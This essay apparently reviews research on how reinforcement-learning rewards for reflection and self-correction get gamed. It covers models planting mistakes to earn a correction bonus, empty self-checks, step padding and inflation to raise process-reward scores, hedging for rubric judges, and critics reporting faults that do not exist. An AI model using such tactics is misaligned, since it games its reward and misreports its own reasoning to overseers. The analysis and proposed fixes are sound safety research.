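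Nobody has measured how often models derive the right answer and then state a wrong one, which would require counting such traces before and after training. The published evidence consists of accuracy curves, short descriptions and the geometry trace. Ding and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use the failure to justify their own remedies, so they had reason to show a reward that fails clearly. Their results are good evidence that the behaviour can happen, but they are little help in estimating how often an ordinary training run would produce it.

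No frontier developer appears to have reported its own models planting mistakes. In the nearest test, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Flash and saw the model repeat itself rather than plant mistakes. *AI Mistake Seeding* suggests that chatbots might avoid the problem because developers usually reward only the last response in a conversation, so a correction earns no credit for the earlier message that contained the mistake. The post speculates that an outer loop of training, such as selection among populations of models, could still favour planted mistakes, but it gives no example.

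That protection does not extend to reasoning traces, where the mistake and its correction are in the same response and can share the same reward. There is also no obvious reason why larger models would manufacture fewer errors. A model risks the least reward by manufacturing an error on a problem it can already solve, and larger models can solve more problems.

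## Empty self-checks, hedging and invented faults

A model can also collect reflection reward without getting anything wrong first. It can write a check that tests nothing, pad its reasoning with doubts and trivial steps, or report a fault that does not exist. These behaviors don't put the final answer at risk the way a manufactured error does, so they arise more easily, and rewarding text that looks like reflection is enough to produce them.

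### Why an empty check earns as much as a real one

An *empty self-check* is text that looks like a check but has no effect on the answer and would not have caught an error. "Let me verify this. Yes, that is correct" is usually one. Rewards encourage empty self-checks when they give credit for reflective words such as "wait", for special tags, or for a reflection section that every response must contain.

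Suppose a model gets 1 for a right final answer and a bonus *b* for including a check. A real check may change the answer, so on average it earns the final accuracy plus *b*. An empty check leaves the first answer alone, so it earns the first-attempt accuracy plus *b*. The difference is

real check − empty check = final accuracy − first-attempt accuracy = net gain

The bonus is the same for real and empty checks, so however large it is, it encourages the model to write checks but gives it no reason to make them real. When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its answers, its accuracy fell by 11.2 points, so an empty check would have earned 0.112 more reward on average than the real one. The reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied gained 1.4 to 3.5 points from everything they wrote after their first answer. A real check therefore earned them more than an empty one,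 but by at most 0.035, and even a small length penalty could cancel that advantage.

The SRPO reward from Wan and colleagues gives a model no reason to answer wrongly first, but it can still reward an empty self-check. A model whose first answer is correct can earn up to 0.60 for its reflection merely by approving the solution.

The closest controlled test of a reflection bonus is CHERRL, an environment that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built for *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge model scores a response normally, and another adds 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. Two of these bonuses resemble rewards for reflection. Rewarding the use of specific words is like rewarding "wait", and rewarding explicit self-praise is like rewarding a model for certifying its own work.

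A model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the word bonus and the self-praise bonus on both instruction-following tasks and medical questions. In the instruction-following runs, it began exploiting the word bonus around step 116 and the self-praise bonus around step 478. The table shows how the trained models scored on a benchmark for each kind of task.

| Training | Instruction following | Medical questions |
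|---|---|---|
| none | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse on both than it was at the start. A response still had to satisfy the normal judge to earn a full score, but including this quality score in the reward did not prevent the damage.

The model failed to exploit two of the eight combinations of feature and task, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by chance. It also tended to exploit features sooner if they often accompanied good answers early in training. Both findings suggest that a model would quickly learn to exploit a bonus for reflective words. Reasoning models already write such words constantly, and Kang and colleagues found that these models reflect more on easy problems, where the answer is usually right.

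A bonus for the form of reasoning does not always lead to empty text, however. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model a reward of 3.0 for writing at least three lines of thinking, whether or not the answer was right. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, the trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average. Its correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and its incorrect ones 5.51, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Padding would probably have produced the opposite pattern.

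The design of the bonus may explain the result. It stops growing at three lines, so a model that already writes six gains nothing by adding more. If nearly every trace earns the bonus, the bonus also does little to distinguish one trace from another. The audit rules out only the crudest padding, since a line of arithmetic can still be redundant.

### How often reflection changes the answer

Ding and colleagues appended either "Wait" or "Alternatively" to the same reasoning model's responses and let it continue. "Wait" made 0.2% of the answers wrong and corrected slightly more. "Alternatively" made 0.3% wrong and corrected none. Neither word changed the correctness of more than 0.5% of the answers, so a designer who rewarded these words would be rewarding something with almost no effect on this model's accuracy.

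Models can repeat an earlier answer even when they are shown that it is wrong. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) asked models to find an item in a picture of a table and give its pixel coordinates. After each guess, they showed the model a close-up with a red dot at the spot it had chosen and prompted it to criticize and refine its guess. The reflection turns repeated the earlier prediction in 77.3% of traces from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 58.0% of traces from the 7-billion-parameter version.

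Most of these repeated predictions were wrong. The smaller model was right only 5.6% of the time, so it repeated a wrong prediction in at least 71.7% of its traces. Changing the prediction more often did not help much either. On bar charts, the same model repeated its prediction in only 14.7% of traces, but its accuracy was 12.0% with reflection and 13.1% without.

### Whether the answer depends on the check

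A reflection that leaves the answer unchanged can still be a real check. A person who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it, because the second sum would have exposed a mistake in the first. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory, so that share is an upper limit on empty checks. To tell empty checks from real ones, researchers have to remove or alter the check and see what happens.

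Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as the first one appeared. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the model wrote 29.9% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, an easier set, it wrote about half as much and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points. Most of the deleted text was therefore unnecessary, but not all of it. The error rate across the five sets rose by a quarter, though some of that increase may come from the classifier stopping the model too early.

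Deletion shows what the reflections are worth together, but not which of them matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps by making small random changes to the numbers in them. After each step, they cut off the reasoning, asked for the final result, and measured the model's confidence in the answer that it had reached with its full reasoning. They ran the test once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed this step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to see whether this step alone could lead it to the answer. The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two effects:

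score = ½ × (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|)

Running the test both ways matters for self-checks. A sound check often repeats what the earlier steps established, so altering it while those steps are intact may have no effect, even if the model uses it. If the earlier steps are corrupted and the check is left correct, a model that uses its checks should follow the check.

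Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checked the result by redoing the subtraction. Changing a 1 to a 4 in the check had almost no effect on the model's confidence in cot *x*.

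The score seems to reflect how much a step affects accuracy, since removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own reasoning with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its average output on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

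Some ignored checks contained the information the model needed. Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the earlier steps were wrong, the self-check was right, and the model followed the earlier steps anyway. During the check, they then added to the model's activations a vector that points from the typical activations of decorative steps toward those of influential ones. At the most effective layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of the cases. In those cases, the model had failed to use a good check, and a reader or judge could not have known this from the text alone.

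The test would give a low score even to a step the model had taken into account if the model treated the altered number as a slip and disregarded it. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and suited mainly to mathematics. It also cannot show why a model wrote a decorative step.

### Idle checks without a reward for checking

Many models write empty self-checks without being rewarded for it. Tang and colleagues only prompted the models that repeated their predictions, so a reflection reward cannot be the cause. Kang and colleagues examined eight reasoning models, four of which had learned by imitating other models' traces. The reflections of these four were as rarely corrective as those of the four trained with reinforcement learning.

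Models can pick up empty self-checks by imitation, because reflective traces make good training data even when they don't teach self-correction. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies each of a Llama model and a Qwen model, one on traces cut off at the first candidate answer and the other on traces cut off at the sixth, with the same total number of tokens in each set. The longer traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection shows a model more ways to solve each problem. Training on more successful corrections made no difference to how often a right answer followed a wrong one, which was about 5% of the time for Llama and 4% for Qwen whether all the training traces contained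 a correction or none did.

Reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't reliably make checks useful. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. This fits the way GRPO assigns credit. In a correct trace, a check that contributes nothing receives the same positive advantage as the reasoning that solved the problem, so GRPO doesn't single it out for removal.

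An outcome reward can also eliminate useful checks. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B to revise its path through a maze after seeing the path drawn on the map. On mazes larger than those used in training, the revisions added 11.0 points of accuracy. After GRPO with only an outcome reward, the model proposed one path and stopped, and its accuracy on the larger mazes fell from 40.8% to 36.0%. Revising may have helped too little on the small training mazes for GRPO to preserve it.

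An empty check is weak evidence that a model has gamed a reward. Better evidence would come from comparing two training runs that start from the same model and differ only in whether they use the reflection reward. If checks become more common only in the run with the reward, and the fix rate doesn't rise with them, the reward is probably reinforcing the appearance of self-correction.

### Padding to raise a step score

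A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the designer has to combine those scores into one reward. Suppose a solution has five steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model that wrote it adds three restatements of things it has already shown, each scoring 0.9.

| How the scores are combined | Original solution | With three restatements |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 4.1 | 6.8 |
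| average | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Summing step scores rewards every added step. Averaging them rewards adding steps that score above the current average, as trivially correct steps usually do. Taking the minimum gives no reward for padding, because only the weakest step counts.

*Stop Summation* compared the sum with the minimum in training. With the sum, the model learned to write general thinking instead of solving problems, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%.

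The minimum did not prevent gaming permanently. Around training step 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader scores each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. The minimum may also encourage this, because each further step can lower the reward but never raise it. Supplying an answer key for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems reduced the gaming and raised the average to 53.3%.

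Even checking answers against a key did not prevent all padding. In another run, which doubled the weight on the step scores, long and repetitive responses that reached the right answer began to appear at training step 361. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition detector missed.

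Models can also game rewards that average over steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward that added 0.4 times the share of steps the grader marked correct to 0.6 times its verdict on the whole solution. They describe "step inflation", in which a model splits simple operations into many small steps to raise the share marked correct. If a solution has three right steps and one wrong one, the share is 3/4 and contributes 0.30 to the reward. Splitting each right step into four raises the share to 12/13 and the contribution to 0.37, although the error is still there. Under GRPO, that difference can decide the update when all solutions in a group get the same verdict. Rahman and colleagues also saw models collapse a whole solution into a single step, which leaves the grader only one step to judge.

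Other rewards have produced cruder padding. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a reward for longer reasoning about charts led a model to write several identical steps, and training could collapse permanently. The revised reward gave half of the length reward at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, and gave none for long runs of blank lines. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that, with two ordinary kinds of process reward model, the reward rose quickly while the responses became almost entirely repetitive and accuracy fell. Tying the step rewards to the final outcome, a method similar to the correctness gate, suppressed the repetition.

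### Hedging for a judge

A judge model that favours caution rewards a policy for adding doubts, warnings and qualifications. The incentive is clearest when the judge uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns by including something desirable or avoiding something undesirable. Suppose a rubric has ten equal items, nine that ask for content and one that forbids false claims. Adding a paragraph that satisfies two more content items raises the reward by 0.2, while any false claims in it lower the reward by at most 0.1, however many there are.

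Real rubrics are about as lopsided. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for medical and scientific questions and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something. Only 8.6% depended on whether the response was true or on what it left out. Some items rewarded safety warnings, which a model can supply with a standard disclaimer.

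Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the medical questions using a fairly reliable judge. They asked three stronger models to compare its responses with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

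This is good evidence of padding, but weaker evidence of hedging. The model satisfied 42.5% of the rubric items that reward presence, up from 27.6%, but that figure combines disclaimers with facts and formatting. Mahmoud and colleagues also point out that the link between those items and the drop in quality is only a correlation. To test whether the rubric is the cause, they propose changing its weights or adding items that penalize errors.

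A weak judge is more likely to reward empty reflection. For rubric items on which the policy had just begun to earn credit, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how much of that credit all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in the medical domain, the share rose from 39% to 65%. With the better training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the rejected cases, the training judge had given credit for something that the response never stated or supported. The same mistake can happen with a rubric item such as "verifies the result", because a sentence claiming to have verified it may be enough to earn credit. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled a judge.

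### Critics that report faults that do not exist

Reflection rewards often give credit for finding errors, which also encourages models to report errors that don't exist. With the step values from the earlier example, deliberately making an error and then correcting it earns a net 0.10. A model that says "wait, that step is wrong" about a correct step, and then reaches the same result again, could earn 0.50 because it avoids the 0.40 penalty for making an error. This works only if the grader accepts the claim without going back to mark the original step as wrong, in which case inventing an error is also safer than making one.

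Critic models, which are trained to find faults, show how this happens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained critics to criticize two responses and choose the better one. They rewarded a critic for matching human reviewers' criticisms. When the reward was *recall*, the share of the human criticisms that the critic also made, the critic learned to write far too many criticisms.

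Suppose a human reviewer finds three faults. A careful critic lists four, two of which match the reviewer's, for a recall of 0.67. A critic that lists twenty and matches all three has a recall of 1, even though its other seventeen match nothing the reviewer said. Wang and colleagues switched to the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the critic's own points that match. The careful critic then scores 0.57 and the critic that listed twenty scores 0.26. This removed the reward for quantity alone, but later in training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms.

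Rewarding only the critic's final choice does not solve the problem either. A critic choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, whatever reasons it gives. Wang and colleagues found flawed criticisms behind 20% to 30% of leading models' correct choices, and more for some. The figures were 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were much rarer, because a model seldom reaches the right number by luck.

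### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek's researchers faced the same weakness in a model that grades mathematical proofs. In Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the grader, called the verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Human experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's original reward was

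reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the response contains the required parts and 0 otherwise.

This reward completely ignored the faults that the verifier reported. If an expert gave a proof 0 because of a false lemma, a verifier that also gave 0 but reported a gap that didn't exist would earn the full reward.

The formula can also lead an uncertain verifier to invent faults. Suppose the verifier assigns a proof a 40% chance of deserving 1, a 40% chance of deserving 0, and a 20% chance of deserving 0.5. Scoring it 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while scoring it 0 or 1 earns 0.5. But a score of 0.5 means that the proof has minor flaws, so the verifier has to name some, whether or not it has found any.

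Shao and colleagues repaired the reward with *meta-verification*, in which another model reviews the verifier's review. Experts scored a set of reviews on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those judgments. Its quality score became a third factor:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of the review

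Because the factors are multiplied, giving a proof the right score no longer makes up for inventing problems in it. The verifier that reported a nonexistent gap would now receive a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier gave its review a quality score of 0. On held-out proofs, average review quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, after the verifier had trained on its feedback. Some of the gain could come from reviews that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more truthful. Off-the-shelf models can be poor at judging whether a criticism is correct. In a test by Wang and colleagues with just 49 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 27%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had the advantage of training on expert judgments.

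The researchers also used meta-verification to label new proofs, where an invented fault could spread into later training. They generated many reviews of each proof and ran the meta-verifier several times on each review that reported a problem. A reported problem counted only if most of these runs confirmed it, and a proof received a low score only if enough confirmed reviews agreed on that score. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

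Shao and colleagues then applied the idea to self-checks. When they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on whether the self-assessment gave an accurate score and described real problems. The table shows the maximum reward for each combination.

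| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns more than hiding it, and doubting a perfect proof lowers the reward by 0.12, before any penalty for invented problems. The reward also doesn't encourage deliberate errors. A model that leaves a flaw in its proof so that it can report it earns at most 0.62, and one that plants a flaw and fixes it before finishing earns no more than one that was right from the start.

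The resulting self-assessments were informative. The researchers had the model refine its proofs in 32 separate attempts at each problem, then chose the proof it had scored highest. The verifier scored these chosen proofs significantly higher than the average attempt. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the genuine faults in its own proof.

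## Paying only for net improvement

A designer can reward reflection for its effect on the answer rather than for how reflective the text looks. A *net-improvement bonus* is proportional to the final answer's score minus the first attempt's score. An empty self-check earns nothing because it leaves the score unchanged. The model also earns nothing if it invents a fault and then returns to the same answer, and changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers its reward. But the model writes both attempts, so it can also earn the bonus by making the first one worse.

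The main example is SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2024. Added up over the whole trace, its rewards for a wrong first attempt followed by a right one are more than five times those for two right attempts. Yet the models' first attempts improved on mathematics and hardly changed on programming. SCoRe never applies the bonus for correction to the first attempt's tokens, which is probably why the models didn't learn to get that attempt wrong.

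### Behaviour collapse

Kumar and colleagues added a bonus because ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught their model to correct itself. Without the bonus, they had the model answer twice, rewarded only the second attempt, and trained it only on that attempt's tokens. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. This behaviour collapse can happen because repeating a right answer gets the same reward as correcting a wrong one.

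Imitation did not work much better. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own successful corrections, it learned to change answers but not when to change them. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. Adding examples in which both attempts were right stopped most of the needless changes, but the net gain was only 0.4 points. Training on wrong answers paired with separately written right ones produced a net gain of 1.8 points. When they added right-to-right examples to those pairs, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one.

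### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second of the model's two attempts and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first close to what the untrained model would write. The penalty's coefficient is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that applies throughout. The model therefore has to increase its reward mainly by improving its second attempt.

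The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two attempts, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α sets its size. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and used 10.

They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. For programming, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the MBPP set and tested it on the 164 problems in HumanEval.

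| Test | Training | First attempt | Final answer | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the net gain from self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of that came from leaving right answers alone, because the share of answers that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points and the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from just under 10%. It improved more at fixing errors in programming, where that rate rose from 17% to 32%.

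Kumar and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method and repeated the MATH experiment.

| Version | First attempt | Final answer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| no bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| no first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| imitation in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| no first attempts from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |
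| trained to answer only once | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The bonus added 1.8 points to final accuracy, or nine of the 500 problems. That is a small gain for such a large bonus, and it could be partly chance, since the table lists only one result per version and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

### Why a large bonus can reward failure

Adding the rewards for both attempts to the bonus gives

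*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂

When α is above 1, the coefficient of *r*₁ is negative, so a right first attempt lowers the total. The model's own first attempt is the baseline for measuring its improvement, so a worse first attempt leaves more room to improve.

| Transition | Total reward | With α = 1 | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-to-right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| wrong-to-right | 1 + α | 2 | 11 |
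| wrong-to-wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right-to-wrong | 1 − α | 0 | −9 |
| Break-even fix rate | 2/(1 + α) | 1 | 0.18 |

With α at 10, failing first would earn more than being right twice even if the model repaired slightly fewer than one in five of its errors. A model could sometimes reach that rate without making easy errors on purpose. The trained programming model repaired 32% of its wrong first attempts, so a wrong first attempt was worth about 3.5 in total reward on average, compared with 2 for being right twice. On MATH, where the model repaired 14.5%, a wrong first attempt was worth about 1.6.

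### Why SCoRe's first attempts held up

SCoRe's first attempts did not collapse, although these totals suggest they should have. First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval, which is only two problems out of 164. On MATH, it was identical with and without the bonus. If the bonus had encouraged deliberate errors, first attempts should have been better without it.

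The best explanation is in the appendix that Kumar and colleagues added to the 2025 version of their paper. During the second stage, the training algorithm rewards the first attempt's tokens with *r*₁ alone and applies the bonus only to the second attempt's tokens. A wrong first attempt therefore loses its reward of 1 and gains nothing from the correction, whatever the value of α.

With the bonus, the second attempt's reward is 11*r*₂ − 10*r*₁ when α is 10. Because *r*₁ is already fixed when the model begins its second attempt, subtracting 10*r*₁ affects every possible second attempt equally and, averaged over many samples, favours none of them. The bonus therefore works mainly by making a right second attempt count 11 times as much as a right first attempt. It also makes the KL penalty on the second attempt weaker relative to the reward.

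Models can again gain by failing first if training passes some of the later reward back to the first attempt. If it passes back a share *g*, the first attempt earns 1 + *g* when both attempts are right and *g*(1 + α) when only the second is, so failing first can earn more whenever α is greater than 1/*g*. Kumar and colleagues report one such run, which ended in behaviour collapse. Its *g* was 0.8 and its α was 1, below the threshold of 1.25. With α at 10, the first attempt would have earned 8.8 if it was wrong and the second was right, but 1.8 if both were right. They report no run with that combination, so SCoRe's good results don't show that a large bonus is safe when part of it is passed back to the first attempt.

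Other features of the training explain less. The KL penalty in the second stage is too weak to prevent deliberate errors. Suppose the original model would put a particular wrong answer in the box once in a million tries. Learning to put it there every time would add about 14 to the divergence, which at a coefficient of 0.01 is a penalty of only 0.14. The deliberate error would increase the reward by 9. The first stage has a stronger penalty but no bonus to exploit.

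SCoRe trained its model for 3,000 steps on mathematics and 1,500 on programming, whereas Ding and colleagues saw reward hacking after about 200. Steps in different experiments are not strictly comparable, but SCoRe's model had many opportunities to learn the exploit.

Kumar and colleagues selected the version of each model with the highest training reward, but they don't say whether that reward included the bonus. If it did, the selection would have favoured a model that made deliberate errors. If the reward counted only right answers, the selection could have hidden a decline late in training.

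The errors that Kumar and colleagues published look like genuine mistakes. In one problem, the model had to combine two vectors and made a sign error in the last entry, writing −13 instead of −7. On its second attempt, it wrote out the intermediate vectors and got −7. They noticed that the trained model tended to show more steps in some calculations to avoid mistakes. A model could exploit the bonus by showing the extra steps only on its second attempt, without ever writing an answer it knew was wrong, but that too should have lowered first-attempt accuracy.

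A smaller experiment also supports this. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, to make three attempts at each MATH problem. Before the final stage of training, its accuracy was 16.6% on the first attempt and 23.2% on the third. The final stage, which included bonuses for improvement, raised these to 23.0% and 24.0%. The net gain shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0 because the model had learned to give the right answer sooner.

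Keeping the bonus away from the first attempt gives only partial protection, because the same network writes both attempts and training the second can change the first. In the run that produced behaviour collapse, Kumar and colleagues trained only the second attempt's tokens, yet first attempts improved too. Bad habits learned on the second attempt could spread to the first in the same way.

### A replication with the same bonus

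In November 2026, Abbasloo and Cheng published results for SCoRe, again with α at 10, to compare it with their own method on two open models. Each model trained on questions it had originally answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time, which left plenty of errors to correct. The table shows first-answer accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks and three training runs.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
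|---|---|---|
| none | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| four other methods | 54.1–55.6% | 36.9–37.1% |

Qwen's first answers were about as good with SCoRe as with the other methods. Gemma's first answers improved with SCoRe, but finished about 4 points behind those from the other methods. SCoRe's results also varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points in its average on Gemma, compared with 0.5 or less for the other methods.

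Gemma also made more formatting mistakes with SCoRe. During training, between 4.8% and 5.4% of its first answers were in an unreadable format, compared with less than 2% for every other method. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, and a model can fix it without redoing any reasoning, so bad formatting would be a very easy way to create an error to correct.

These results are consistent with the bonus having weakened Gemma's first answers, but they don't establish it. With only three runs and a standard deviation of 3.7, the average is uncertain by about 2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Nearly half of the gap comes from one school mathematics benchmark, on which SCoRe's results varied especially widely between runs. On a set of olympiad problems, SCoRe's first answers were the most accurate of all.

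Another possible cause is that SCoRe's first stage held Gemma's first answers close to the original model's for 50 of its 100 training steps, which left them less time to improve. SCoRe's reward also lacks the extra penalty for unreadable answers that Abbasloo and Cheng's own method has. If 5% of Gemma's answers were also unreadable in the tests, that alone could explain about 2 of the missing 4 points.

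It is unclear whether the bonus could affect the first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each attempt received only its own reward, as in the original, or that the first attempt also received the second attempt's full reward. Under the second reading, the first attempt would receive 11 if it was wrong and then corrected, but 2 if both answers were right. Another run with the same two stages and no bonus would show whether the bonus was responsible.

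Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing models in their own codebase make first answers worse in order to correct them. They give no details of those runs, so we can't tell which reward caused the problem.

### Rewarding the first attempt as well

The standard way to add a bonus without creating an exploit comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's work in 1999. It is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and sets the bonus for each step equal to the change in potential. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses along any route then add up to

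potential at the end − potential at the start

A loop earns no net bonus because it ends where it began. In Klassen's example, going back and forth gained 1 point because stepping away didn't reduce the bonus. If stepping away takes back the 3-point bonus, the same round trip loses 2 points.

For self-correction, the potential can be α times the score of the model's current answer, starting at zero before the model has answered. The first attempt then earns a bonus of α*r*₁ and the second earns α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), for a total of α*r*₂. SCoRe's formula includes only the second bonus, so a correct first answer reduces the model's bonus without having earned one to offset the reduction.

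| Transition | SCoRe's bonus, α = 10 | Potential-based bonus, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| right-to-right | 2 | 12 |
| wrong-to-right | 11 | 11 |
| wrong-to-wrong | 0 | 0 |
| right-to-wrong | −9 | 1 |
| Break-even fix rate | 0.18 | 1.09 |

A right first attempt now adds 1 to the total reward, however large α is, so even a model that could repair every error would earn less by making one deliberately. The strict form of the method also resets the potential to zero at the end, which removes the remaining α*r*₂ and leaves the original rewards of 2 for right-to-right and 1 for wrong-to-right.

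The drawback is that the special encouragement to self-correct disappears too. The total bonus depends only on the final answer, so a model earns the same bonus for correcting an error as for repeating a right answer. Behaviour collapse occurred under these conditions. If each attempt receives only its own reward, as in SCoRe, the additional bonus makes a right first attempt count 11 times as much, the same as a right second attempt, so the two attempts have equal weight, as they would with no bonus.

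SCoRe's first stage would still help, since it separates the two attempts without using the bonus. The MATH run with no bonus gives a rough idea of what would remain, with a net gain of 2.6 points instead of 4.4 and a final accuracy of 62.6% instead of 64.4%. A designer who could not keep the bonus from affecting the first attempt might reasonably accept that loss.

### A baseline the model cannot lower

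Another option is to measure improvement against a frozen copy of the original model. If the frozen model answers a problem correctly a fraction *b* of the time, the bonus becomes α(*r*₂ − *b*), and nothing the policy writes can change *b*. Abbasloo and Cheng sampled 32 answers per question from each untrained model to choose their training questions, and those samples could also be used to estimate *b*.

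If *b* is 0.4 and α is 10, right-to-right earns 8 in total and wrong-to-right earns 7, so a deliberate error no longer helps. But in algorithms such as GRPO, the baseline cancels out, because every trace on a problem has the same 10*b* subtracted from its reward and the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean. This leaves an extra reward for a right final answer, just as the potential-based bonus does, so a frozen baseline brings back the same risk of behaviour collapse.

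A stronger version also freezes the first attempts. The policy learns only to correct answers written in advance, so it cannot plant errors during training. But it may learn to correct mistakes unlike its own. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed collection of corrections, it got better at correcting the original model's errors and worse at correcting the ones it now made itself. In their SCoRe experiments, the version trained without first attempts from the current model had a net gain of only 0.2 points. Mixing in some answers from the original model did help, particularly when training data was limited.

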